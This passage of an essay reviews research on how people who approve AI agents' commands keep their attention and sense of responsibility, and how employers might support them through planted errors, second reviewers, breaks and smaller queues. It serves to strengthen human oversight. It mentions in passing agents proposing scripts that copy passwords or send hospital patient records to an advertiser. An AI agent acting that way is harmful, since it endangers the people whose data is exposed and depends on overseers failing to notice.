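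An AI system had greyed out some of the actions as unsafe. Depending on their group, people could choose from all six actions, four, two or only one. In the first nine emergencies, the correct action was among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everybody experienced at least one crash. People then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

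People who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could choose from two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had been less able to understand or foresee it. Felt responsibility didn't differ significantly among people with two, four or six options, although groups of roughly 70 could be too small to detect a slight difference.

The group with one option also chose more accurately and faster in the first nine emergencies, but this doesn't show better judgement, because the only button that worked was the right one. More surprisingly, people with two options did no better than people with six, even though a random guess should be right half the time with two options and only one time in six with six. The AI system removed the least suitable actions first, so it may mostly have removed ones that people would have rejected anyway.

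Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against "pseudo-choices", which look like control but give none, and believe their results support this warning. But the tenth emergency was a pseudo-choice, because every action crashed the drone, and people with two buttons still felt more responsible than people with one. Their choices had mattered in the previous nine rounds, which may have affected how responsible they felt in the tenth. Still, the result suggests that felt responsibility depends on the appearance of choice. If an employer added a second button to a decision the software had already made, the reviewer might feel guiltier without gaining any control.

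The paper's abstract says that ratings of the AI system and its developer stayed the same across the groups, but the detailed results include a significant difference for the AI system between the one-option and six-option groups. Because participants rated the AI system as responsible, Faas and colleagues suspect that they saw it as a moral agent. That doesn't follow, since people also call a worn brake responsible for a crash without blaming it. A single rating straight after an imaginary crash also can't show what overseers would feel after a real one.

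### The feeling of having done it

Other researchers have studied the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which this feeling was strongest when people had the most options, weaker with a medium number and weakest with only one. The drone overseers' felt responsibility, by contrast, dropped only when they had just one option left.

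The sense of agency and felt responsibility are related but different. A parent can feel responsible for a window their child broke without feeling that they threw the ball themselves. The difference matters for supervisors because they often have to answer for something they allowed to happen.

Researchers can measure the sense of agency by asking people how much they caused or controlled an event. They can also use intentional binding, an illusion in which the time between a voluntary action and its effect seems shorter than it was. Researchers take a longer perceived gap as a sign that the person felt less agency.

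Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures with 13 people who weren't pilots. They watched over a simulated aircraft and changed its heading whenever another aircraft got in the way. Software did more of the work in some blocks than in others:

| Level of automation | Who chooses the new heading | Who dials it in | Who presses the button to engage it |
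|---|---|---|---|
| None of these steps | Person | Person | Person |
| Decision | Software | Person | Person |
| Decision and dialling | Software | Software | Person |
| Everything | Software | Software | Software |

With each step towards full automation, people felt less that they had caused the manoeuvre, and they judged the gap between engaging the command and its result to be longer. A reviewer who approves an agent's commands is in much the same position as the person who only pressed the button. The manoeuvre would not have happened without that press, but people felt less agency when they only pressed the button than when they dialled in the heading.

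For each participant, the two measures correlated closely across the four levels (−0.84 on average). Berberian and colleagues take this as support for using the time illusion to measure agency. But each correlation rests on only four points, and both measures changed with the level of automation, so they would probably have correlated strongly even without a direct connection between them. The illusion also did not vary with automation at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds.

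More automation doesn't always weaken people's sense of control. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked 60 people to follow a moving target with a joystick while software secretly corrected part of their error. People felt more in control with some help than with none, apparently because they seemed to be doing well. Their sense of control began to decline only when the software corrected more than 90% of the error.

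Automation took over whole steps of the task in Berberian's experiment, while Ueda's participants kept steering throughout. A small continuous contribution may therefore be enough to maintain the sense of agency. This may not be desirable, because Ueda's participants felt in control of a cursor that the software was largely steering.

A more recent pair of experiments is closer to the use of AI agents, because the computer acted on people's instructions. For the second, reported in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) analysed data from 47 people who played a simple game. The player pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a character moved that way to gain or lose points. In some rounds the player chose the direction, and in others the player pressed the space bar and the computer picked at random.

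The time illusion appeared between the key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the movement, whether or not people had chosen the direction. When the researchers asked outright, however, people who had chosen the direction mostly said that they had caused the movement, and people who had pressed the space bar mostly said that they hadn't. Someone who instructs an agent may therefore have no gut feeling of causing the result but still accept, on reflection, that they did. Didion and colleagues recommend designs that make people stop and reflect.

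Their claim that people felt no agency over the movement is less secure than it sounds. They analysed how far each estimate departed from what a statistical model predicted for a gap of that length. These departures average about zero over the whole experiment, so if one gap seems too short, the other will tend to seem too long. The difference between the two gaps is sound, and the researchers report a similar pattern in the raw errors. But the second gap also started with the computer's voice rather than an action by the player.

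### Whether weaker agency makes people slower to stop

One set of experiments found that automation made people, if anything, more willing to step in, although feeling less in control might be expected to make them less willing. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) analysed 55 students who earned a little money each time a balloon on the screen grew, and lost that balloon's earnings if it burst. In one version, the students pumped by hand. In the other, a simple form of supervisory control, the computer kept pumping until they told it to stop.

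The students stopped sooner when the computer pumped the balloon, after an average of 14.8 pumps compared with 17.0 when they pumped by hand (counting only balloons that didn't burst). In a later experiment, 43 students had a weaker sense of agency and took less risk at higher levels of automation. If anything, feeling less in control made them more cautious. But the students saw balloons burst regularly and lost their own money each time, whereas the reviewer sees a bad action about once a week and most of the harm falls on other people.

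It is also unclear whether a more reliable system strengthens or weakens its supervisor's sense of agency. Chen and Zhang found that a more reliable aid strengthened it, but they cite an experiment by Vantrepotte and others in which operators felt more agency over a less reliable system, perhaps because it made them think harder.

### When feeling less responsible is accurate

People who supervise a capable machine may feel less responsible because they really are contributing less. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use a formula for a person's share in a decision made with the help of a machine:

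Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is what the person does and Y is the machine's classification. H(X), the entropy of X, measures how uncertain an outsider is about the person's decision. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the outsider knows what the machine recommended. If the outsider can always predict the decision from the recommendation, the person's share is zero.

Suppose a program flags 10% of an agent's commands as suspicious. A reviewer who stops every flagged command and no others has a share of zero. A reviewer who uses their own judgement to choose half of the flagged commands to stop, and stops no others, has a share of about 35% (0.1 bits divided by 0.286 bits).

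In two laboratory experiments, people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The formula's predictions correlated strongly with both the share people actually contributed and the share they thought they had contributed. The exception was people who were bad at the task but had a very good system. They relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal. People generally had a fair idea of their own contribution. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop doesn't ensure that the person contributes anything meaningful.

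The formula measures only how much a reviewer contributes causally, not the quality of the contribution. A reviewer who ignored the program and decided every command by coin toss would have a share of 100%. The formula also leaves out duties. A lifeguard has no effect on most people's swims but is still responsible for watching them. Similarly, a reviewer who correctly believes they added almost nothing today would be wrong to conclude that the work isn't their concern.

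### The moral crumple zone

Other people may hold a supervisor responsible for far more than the supervisor could control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation.

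One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank that operators used as a guide stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

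Elish acknowledges that the operators made it worse, but she objects to accounts that stop there. Operator error was also only part of the cause when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the woman, and Uber's system had switched off the automatic braking that would probably have stopped the car in time. The safety driver was looking down, and police said she had been streaming a television programme. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She deserved part of the blame because she could have watched the road, but the people who disabled the automatic braking also had control over the outcome.

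Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that these accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had found the fault. The technicians also could not have seen that anything was wrong. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

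Experiments on how the public assigns blame have had mixed results. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. *Who’s to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found across three studies with 628 people that participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, readers of a legal case held the human less responsible as the AI's role grew, with average ratings falling from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 out of 7.

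These findings may be compatible. Most people agree that drivers should watch the road, so a driver who fails to brake looks like the one who broke a rule. Readers of written scenarios also learn exactly what the machine did, but after a real accident, the public often sees the operator on video within days and learns about the software months later.

### Demanding endurance without giving control

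TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) interviews two of its professors about how people can keep meaningful control over automated systems. One of them, David Abbink, argues that the responsibility assigned to a person must be proportionate to their ability and authority to control the system. By this standard, a driver who didn't have enough time to take over from the autopilot isn't responsible for a resulting crash.

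The same reasoning limits how much moral endurance an employer can demand. If a quota leaves reviewers no time to read a script, the approval log will still name them, but an employer that expects them to feel responsible for the script is asking them to feel guilty about somebody else's decision. Reviewers who do feel responsible will be more exposed to moral injury when something goes wrong, and the others will learn to stop caring.

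An employer might reply that a reviewer with limited control can still refuse to approve what they haven't read, and can report that the quota makes reading impossible. It is fair to expect this if refusing is a real option. But if every refusal lowers the reviewer's rating, and three low ratings lead to dismissal, the reviewer has only formal authority to refuse, and using it takes courage.

An employer can check in advance whether a supervisor could respond to a failure in time. It can pick a plausible failure and write down what a competent person would see on the screen, when they would see it and what they could still do by then. If it can't complete this exercise, it shouldn't ask supervisors for moral endurance. The Three Mile Island plant would have failed this test because it had no gauge that directly showed the water level in the reactor core.

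### One capacity or several

The four parts may not belong to a single capacity. A reviewer stops a dangerous command only if they notice it, treat it as their concern and act on it. If they notice 90% of such commands, treat 90% of those as their concern and act on 90% of those, they will stop about 73%. If pressure from the queue cuts the rate of acting to 30%, they will stop only about 24%, and even perfect attention and concern would raise that to no more than 30%. An overall score that averaged the parts would hide this problem.

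The experiments give little support to the idea that felt responsibility drives the rest of moral endurance, though the idea is plausible because people who regard an outcome as theirs have a reason to look harder and speak up. The Brussels cadets felt slightly less responsible when they had AI advice, but the researchers reported no effect of the advice on how often the cadets attacked. Chen and Zhang's students felt less in control and stopped sooner.

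Researchers could find out whether moral endurance is a single capacity by measuring its four parts repeatedly in several hundred reviewers. If people strong in one part tended to be strong in the others, and the parts rose and fell together over time, it would make sense to treat them as one capacity. Until then, "moral endurance" is best understood as a label for several things a supervisor needs at once.

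Even less evidence supports the "endurance" half of the label. No published study appears to have followed supervisors' felt responsibility over months of real work, and the experiments on agency and responsibility lasted at most one session. Douer and Meyer (2018) acknowledge in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that their model ignores time. In the TU Delft interview, Abbink said that researchers had yet to test how changes in technology and organisation affect people's experience of responsibility.

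The cadets reported feeling slightly less responsible when they had AI advice. Over a year of supervision, that drop could stay the same, disappear as people got used to the system, or grow until they hardly felt responsible at all. Asking reviewers to rate their responsibility every week would remind them of it, so researchers would also need a second group whom they asked only at the start and the end.

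## Training attention or changing the task

Psychologists have studied attention more than any other part of moral endurance, and they disagree about how far it can improve. Some think people can learn to stay attentive through practice, feedback or better strategies. EU rules take this approach with airport baggage screeners, who must retrain if they miss too many test images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022). Others think the limits of attention are largely biological and that employers should practise accommodation, fitting the task to those limits instead of training people to exceed them.

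The dispute affects who gets the blame after an accident. If attention can be trained, a missed warning suggests poor training or too little effort; otherwise, the fault lies with whoever designed a job that nobody could do.

### The argument that attention is finite

Sharpe and colleagues argue for accommodation. They trace the idea to 1947, when Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed pilots' errors and established that design should start from the person at the controls. Their own argument runs roughly as follows:

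1. Performance on long monitoring tasks declines in laboratories and in many workplaces, even among experienced and motivated people.
2. Attention fluctuates in ways that people can't fully control, whatever the importance of the task.
3. The ability to sustain attention is a fairly stable trait, and even people who are very good at it get worse during a task.
4. Motivation, training and drugs help people make better use of their capacity, but nobody has shown that they raise its upper limit.
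5. So attention may have a biological ceiling, and some monitoring jobs demand more than it allows.
6. So designers should change those jobs instead of relying on training.

They admit that the ceiling is a hypothesis. "None of this is proven to the standard required for strong theoretical commitment," they write. They also suspect that the distinction between hard and soft limits is too blunt. But they think designers can't wait for a settled theory, because companies are already giving people these jobs.

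In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a more strongly worded version of the argument, Sharpe and Tyndall point out that attention rises and falls several times a second. A dip lasting a fraction of a second could matter to someone watching for a flash on a radar screen, but it makes little difference to a reviewer who has 72 seconds for each command. Such dips also can't explain why people get worse over half an hour.

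Stable differences between people don't show that training is useless either. Sharpe and colleagues cite a study of 10,000 people in which sustained attention peaked in young adulthood and then gradually declined. Running speed follows a similar course, and some people stay faster than others, but almost anyone can get faster with training.

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect vigilance is impossible. They say that even elite soldiers and Buddhist monks, who stay attentive for unusually long periods, manage their attention well but still have lapses. This is probably true, but employers don't need perfect vigilance. The testers who faced Anthropic's planted commands refused only 13.6% of them. Training that raised this to 60% would be very valuable even if everyone's attention still lapsed.

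The case for changing the work doesn't depend on a limit to how much training can improve attention, however. If training could help reviewers but took hundreds of hours, shortening the queue might still be the better choice. The choice depends on how much each remedy helps and what resources it requires. Sharpe and colleagues call for experiments that compare the two approaches in the same simulated job.

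### Practice with feedback

Training could raise people's performance throughout a shift or slow its decline. Suppose an untrained reviewer catches 80% of bad commands at the start of a shift and 60% at the end, which averages 70% if the decline is steady. Raising performance by ten points throughout brings the average to 80%. Halving the decline from the same starting level brings it only to 75%. Psychologists are more interested in the decline, because they can use it to study whether attention is depleted with use, but an employer may gain more from raising performance throughout the shift.

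Feedback on performance, which psychologists call knowledge of results, has sometimes done both. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, had students watch a stream of characters that each appeared for 40 milliseconds. They had to press a key for zeros, which made up one in six characters, and ignore Ds and backward Ds. During a ten-second pause after every 90 characters, some students saw an accuracy score and the others saw only a countdown.

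| | Students | Sensitivity (d′) lost per 90 characters, without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (9 minutes) | 595 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Experiment 2 (18 minutes) | 99 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Experiment 3 (first 9 of 18 minutes) | 281 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

In Experiment 1, feedback raised the average hit rate by about six percentage points and nearly removed the decline in sensitivity. In Experiment 2, it raised the hit rate by about 13 points, roughly halved the decline, and made students' criterion shift less. But students with feedback still got significantly worse in Experiment 2, and much of the effect in Experiment 1 came from an improvement right after the first score, so Robison and colleagues' conclusion that feedback eliminated the decline in both experiments overstates the results.

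In Experiment 3, feedback had no significant effect on the level or the decline. The students in this experiment attended a more selective university, performed better from the start and scored higher on tests of reasoning. When Robison and colleagues combined data from Experiments 1 and 3, they found that feedback helped students with low reasoning scores most and those with high scores hardly at all. This may explain why feedback failed in Experiment 3, but the universities and test settings also differed, so the researchers can't rule out other causes. If reasoning ability is the reason, a company that hires very able engineers as reviewers may gain little from feedback.

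The first two experiments are evidence against the idea that attention is a supply that drains at a fixed rate, as is the earlier finding that an $18 stake could keep performance steady. An accuracy score might lead people to try harder, but it can't restore a supply that has run down. However, the longest of these tasks lasted 18 minutes, so attention could still have a limit that appears after several hours.

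Feedback would be more useful as training if its benefits lasted after it stopped. Robison and colleagues describe a study by Teo and others in which soldiers practised spotting improvised bombs. Those who had received feedback did better on a later test without it, but their performance still declined during the test. An experiment on reaction times had a similar result, while another study found no lasting benefit. Practice with feedback may therefore raise people's overall performance without reducing its decline over time. Experiment 3 was meant to test this by withdrawing feedback from one group halfway through, but it couldn't because feedback had no effect in that experiment.

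Robison and colleagues suspect that feedback works by telling people about a decline they haven't noticed. Motivation ratings in Experiment 3 were similar with and without feedback, and an earlier study found that asking people to rate their own performance also slowed the decline. An employer could ask for such ratings at almost no cost. Feedback is harder to provide because somebody has to know the right answer, and a reviewer's mistakes may not be discovered for months.

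### Meditation and computerised training

The best result for the training view comes from a 2010 study of sixty people by Katherine MacLean and colleagues, in which some participants meditated for about five hours a day on a three-month retreat. According to *Kundalini phenomenology as expansion of perceptual capacity*, a speculative article that cites the study as evidence, these participants became better at telling apart lines of slightly different lengths. *A week-long meditation retreat decouples behavioral measures* reports that MacLean's team randomly assigned people to the retreat or a waiting list, and that the training increased sensitivity and reduced the usual decline.

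Meditating is a different task from judging lines, so the benefit carried over from one task to another. But people on a waiting list don't get three months of quiet away from their jobs and have no reason to expect their attention to improve, so the comparison can't separate the effects of quiet and expectation from those of meditation. The training also takes about 450 hours, at five hours a day for three months. At $60 an hour, that would cost an employer $27,000 per reviewer and take up a quarter of the working year.

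A shorter programme with a better comparison group had less effect. *No Sustained Attention Differences in a Longitudinal Randomized Trial* describes a trial of 63 people, randomly assigned to eight weeks of mindfulness training or a health programme with the same structure. The analysis included 54 of them. The groups did not differ in how much their sustained attention improved. There was some evidence that mindfulness helped people tell the images apart, so it may have raised their performance slightly, but it did not slow the decline in performance. The retreat may have worked better because it was far more intensive, or it may have looked better because its comparison group did nothing.

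Computers can also train attention directly. In neurofeedback, people see a signal derived from their own brain activity and learn to control it. Sharpe and Tyndall accept that this has improved performance, but they regard the improvement as better management of a limited capacity. For an employer, it matters more whether the improvement transfers to reviewing commands. People who play an attention game for a month will probably get better at the game, but that doesn't show that they will review commands better. A useful trial would compare them with people who had spent the same time on something else. Several weeks after the training ended, it would test both groups on planted bad commands throughout a shift. Comparing results from the start and end of the shift would show whether the training had improved detection from the start or slowed its decline.

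### Practice with automation failures

Some reviewers pay enough attention but don't expect the system to fail. Training that includes failures is meant to correct this expectation. Experiments that vary how often a system errs offer indirect evidence on whether this works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes one in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Encountering failures may therefore improve detection without restoring it to the manual level.

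The effect of training may also wear off quickly. Suppose a reviewer sees ten bad commands among 100 in training and then 2,000 harmless ones in the first week of work. Someone who simply kept count would go from expecting one bad command in ten to expecting about one in 210. To keep that expectation high, the employer would have to repeat the training or put bad commands into the daily work.

Knowledge of the failures themselves may last longer. A reviewer who has seen how a script can hide a password in a log file is more likely to recognise the next one. This gain in sensitivity would raise the starting level, but it gives no reason to expect a slower decline during a shift. Knowing what a failure looks like also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will look for it, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training doesn't prevent automation bias.

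### Caffeine, modafinil and brain stimulation

Sharpe and colleagues report that caffeine and modafinil, a prescription drug that promotes wakefulness, can substantially reduce the vigilance decrement but don't eliminate it. They suspect that these drugs delay or slow the decline without raising the highest level of vigilance people can sustain, but say the data are too limited to be sure. Hemmerich and colleagues include external stimulation among the factors that can alter the decline. These findings don't give employers a good reason to medicate staff or use electrical brain stimulation on them. A stimulant might help a sleepy reviewer on a night shift, but it would do little for one who is fully awake and expects the next command to be harmless.

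### Breaks, rotation and self-pacing

*Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, reviewed 52 studies of 18 ways to maintain vigilance. The options it lists as easiest for workplaces to sustain include sleep, breaks, changes to the task, meditation, and things people eat or drink. These aren't necessarily the most effective options.

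Researchers haven't settled how long people should work before a break, and safety-critical industries have no agreed maximum based on vigilance research. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of shift planning, finds that the evidence often appears contradictory, perhaps because the jobs differ. Sharpe and colleagues report declines within 5 to 15 minutes, while Sharpe and Tyndall cite research that puts the limit for industrial process control at up to 45 minutes.

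The benefit of a break may also be brief. *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* cites earlier experiments in which performance improved only briefly after a break. Very short pauses don't seem to be enough. Robison's students had ten seconds off about every minute and a half, and those without feedback still got worse. The Swedish triage nurses showed no clear difference between before and after much longer breaks, although their work didn't consist of waiting for rare events.

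Breaks can backfire if the quota stays the same. A reviewer who takes five minutes off after every 30 minutes of work has about 62 seconds instead of 72 for each of 400 actions. On the reading-time curve assumed earlier, the lost time alone would cut the share of bad actions caught from 91% to 87%. The breaks would have to improve attention enough to make up the difference, or the employer would have to accept about 57 fewer reviews a shift.

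Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI. Rotation should help most if the new task makes different demands. If two reviewers only swap queues, both are still looking for a rare bad command among hundreds of harmless ones.

Letting people control their own pace, as the mammography specialists did, may be cheaper than scheduling more breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite a study that found limited evidence of a decline among 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled their own timing. The reviewer's employer would only have to stop enforcing a time limit for each command, but this won't help much if a daily quota of 400 leaves no time to spare.

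### Planted errors

Real threats are rare, so airports have tried to show screeners simulated ones more often through threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener detects it, the system identifies it as a test. The tests also give screeners feedback and produce a score that their employer can monitor.

Laboratory research gives some support to this approach, and few other remedies for missing rare targets have worked. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at failed to improve their search, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. Making them wait before answering didn't help either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues to improve detection. Only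 adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and false alarms rose as well. Caruso and colleagues describe the effect of these bursts as a shift to a looser criterion.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested the airport practice of planting targets throughout the task. In its first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. Each student did 250 of these searches with 50 extra displays added and 250 without. For half the students, the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered among the others. For the rest, the extra displays came in a single burst, and half of them contained a T. Both versions improved detection of the ordinary targets without a significant increase in false alarms. Students also spent about 8% longer on displays without a T.

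However, planting targets mainly helped people find similar-looking targets. In another experiment, students searched for both a T and an O, and the more often a letter had been planted, the better they detected it. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at items resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, but didn't inspect more items overall. A reviewer whose employer always plants commands that delete folders may therefore become good at noticing deletions and still miss a script that copies passwords.

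People can also learn to recognise the fake threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 test images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat had been added to a tray of loose items, but only 8% when it had been added to a bag.

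Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the planted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure the overstatement, but it shows that a good score on planted images guarantees little about how well screeners detect real threats. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more planted threats also do better on a certification test.

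For the reviewer of 400 actions, one planted error a shift would take up only 72 seconds and would raise the number of bad actions from 0.2 to 1.2 per shift. If the reviewer catches three-quarters of the planted errors and everything else stays the same, nearly one stop in five would be justified, compared with one in 28 before, so objecting would no longer feel like an almost certain waste of time.

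A monthly score would still be a poor basis for discipline. Suppose the employer plants 20 errors a month and requires reviewers to catch 12. Someone who normally catches 75% would fail in about 4% of months through bad luck, and someone who catches only 50% would pass in about 25%. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend planted errors for people overseeing AI agents, warn that the results can become workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. The missile officers who shared test answers did this. An employer can reduce these risks by responding to misses with a break or more practice, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and by basing the planted errors on a wide range of real incidents. The software must also block a planted command if the reviewer approves it.

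Lying to people about their performance is a worse way to make them more alert. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that false feedback can reduce misses. But Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated mammography task in which exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people far too ready to see cancer. Reviewers who discovered the deception would also have good reason to ignore true feedback later.

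### A second reviewer

Having two people check the same material is an alternative to planting errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Results from other laboratory studies conflict on whether a second reader reduces misses of rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which people missed fewer targets when each looked for a different kind. For instance, one reviewer could look for commands that destroy data and another for commands that leak it.

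Suppose each of two reviewers catches 75% of bad actions and their misses are unrelated. Together they catch about 94%. With one bad action in 2,000 and an average loss of $10,000, the second check is worth about 94 cents and costs $1.20, so it isn't worth making for every action. One in 40 of the long scripts discussed earlier is bad, so a second ten-minute reading is worth about $47 and costs $10. These figures are optimistic because two people may miss the same well-hidden error. Sharpe and colleagues also warn that each member of a team may assume that a colleague, or the AI system, will catch the problem.

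### Monitoring the operator's state

An employer could measure whether reviewers are alert instead of testing them. Sharpe and colleagues report that pupil size can indicate mental fatigue and disengagement, and that eye movements have revealed fatigue in trainee surgeons. Software could use such signals to suggest a break or reduce the workload. Sharpe and colleagues know of no safety-critical field that has validated standards for using these systems routinely.

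The useful signals also vary from job to job. In *Vigilance Decrement Measurement*, heart rate, skin temperature and eye movements were among the main physiological signs in healthcare. In a driving simulator, the main sign was how much drivers looked at a virtual meeting, their secondary task. An employer might therefore learn little about code reviewers from a system developed for drivers.

Simple sensors are easy to fool. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can put an object on the steering wheel to make a car's sensor register a hand. Software could track how long reviewers spend on each command, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for falling review times alongside steady approval rates. But experts may speed up without getting worse, as the English mammography specialists did, and a warning based on time alone could have interrupted them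 unnecessarily.

An alert reviewer may also approve a bad command because refusing it seems pointless, and a pupil camera can't detect that. In the driving simulator, an emergency-style warning made people take over faster than a calmer one did. But such a warning depends on the system detecting that it needs help, so an agent that wrongly classifies its command as safe won't give one.

### Manual work and fewer approvals

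Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They base this on research into lost skills and report no measured effect on overseers of AI agents. Doing the work themselves should help overseers recognise bad commands, because they would keep writing and correcting scripts. It may also remind them how easily such work goes wrong. Half a day a week would take 10% of a reviewer's time, or about 8,800 reviews a year, so the employer would have to hire more people or have fewer actions reviewed.

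Reviewing fewer actions could improve the reviews. Suppose an automatic check approves 360 of the 400 actions in a shift and sends the other 40 to the reviewer, and those 40 include 90% of the bad ones. The reviewer then has 12 minutes for each action, and about one in 222 is bad instead of one in 2,000. Reviewers would see fewer pointless prompts and could read a long script properly.

The drawback is that 10% of the bad actions never reach a person. To match the old overall catch rate of 75%, the reviewer would have to catch at least 83% of the bad actions in the queue. That seems achievable with ten times as long for each action, if the errors are recognisable from the screen. If the automatic check sends the reviewer less than 75% of the bad actions, even a perfect reviewer could not match the old rate. The employer should therefore have someone examine a sample of the actions that the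 check approves, to find out what it misses.

Changing the question might also help reviewers choose what to read. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes an experiment by Taylor and others in which people picked the item that looked most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The tendency to miss rare targets disappeared, but it came back in a later experiment when people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. A reviewer could pick the most worrying command in each batch and read it closely, but would still have to overcome the expectation that it is harmless.

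Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people record their own judgement before they see the AI system's recommendation. The reviewer would read a script before the agent's explanation of why the script is safe, so that the explanation doesn't shape the reviewer's judgement. This method takes longer, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. It would make more sense for 40 risky actions than for all 400.

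### Matching the remedy to the failure

An employer that knows only that its reviewers miss bad commands can't tell which remedy to choose. Planted errors can help with the diagnosis if the employer also records how often people stop harmless commands and whether they open the files they approve:

| What has gone wrong | What the records should show | What is most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion has become too strict | People stop fewer bad commands and fewer harmless ones | Planted errors, and no penalty for groundless objections |
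| Sensitivity has fallen | People stop fewer bad commands but just as many harmless ones | Clearer information, practice in the underlying work, or a break if the fall comes late in a session |
| Complacency | People leave files unopened even when they are rested and have time | Varied planted errors, and fewer routine approvals |
| Too little time | People catch more when they have longer to read | Fewer actions per person, chosen by risk |

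These patterns can overlap. Daydreaming can look like a stricter criterion, but it calls for a break or a change of task more than encouragement to object. A reviewer under heavy time pressure will leave files unopened, which looks like complacency. The employer should therefore give people enough time before it tests for anything else. If they then open the files and catch the planted errors, the quota was the problem, and attention training would have wasted money.

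The case for training is strongest when reviewers have enough time and look carefully but still can't recognise a bad command. Training then has to teach them more about bad commands, which is a more modest aim than extending their attention. Changing the work is a more promising remedy for complacency and a strict criterion, because both arise largely from what reviewers have learned to expect from the queue. Trainers can tell reviewers to stay suspicious, but each harmless command reviewers see afterwards gives them less reason to do so.

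## Whether the moral part can be trained

Suppose an agent proposes a script that will send a hospital's patient records to an advertising company. The script has no bugs and will do exactly what somebody asked for, so a reviewer who has learned to spot faulty code might approve it.

Moral training could help this reviewer notice a problem, refuse the command while a colleague is waiting, or recover after making the wrong decision. Success at one of these isn't evidence of success at the others. For example, someone who can explain in a classroom why the transfer is wrong may still approve it near the end of the workday.

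### What a good test would measure

The easiest way to evaluate moral training is to ask people what they would do. But people who have just taken a course know which answers their teachers want, and they may not know how they would behave under pressure.

A better test would be unannounced. An employer could randomly assign half of its review teams to the training and have the other half wait. Several months later, on a busy afternoon, researchers would place the patient-records script among the ordinary commands while a colleague pressed for a quick approval. They would count how many reviewers in each group refused or questioned it. They would also have to count refusals of harmless commands, because otherwise a course that made people refuse everything would look like a success.

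Researchers could measure recovery by recording how many actions reviewers stop before and after learning of a serious miss, and how long they take to return to careful checking.

If 40% of untrained reviewers refuse the script and training raises this to 55%, such a test needs about 170 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs more if members of the same team tend to behave alike.

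### Ethics training in Iraq

The closest evidence on conduct comes from the US Army. *Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on moral injury in emergency workers, describes military ethics training as too theoretical and legalistic. It cites a survey in which more than 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines in Iraq had faced ethical situations they didn't know how to respond to. Soldiers also told army researchers that they got little from slide presentations.

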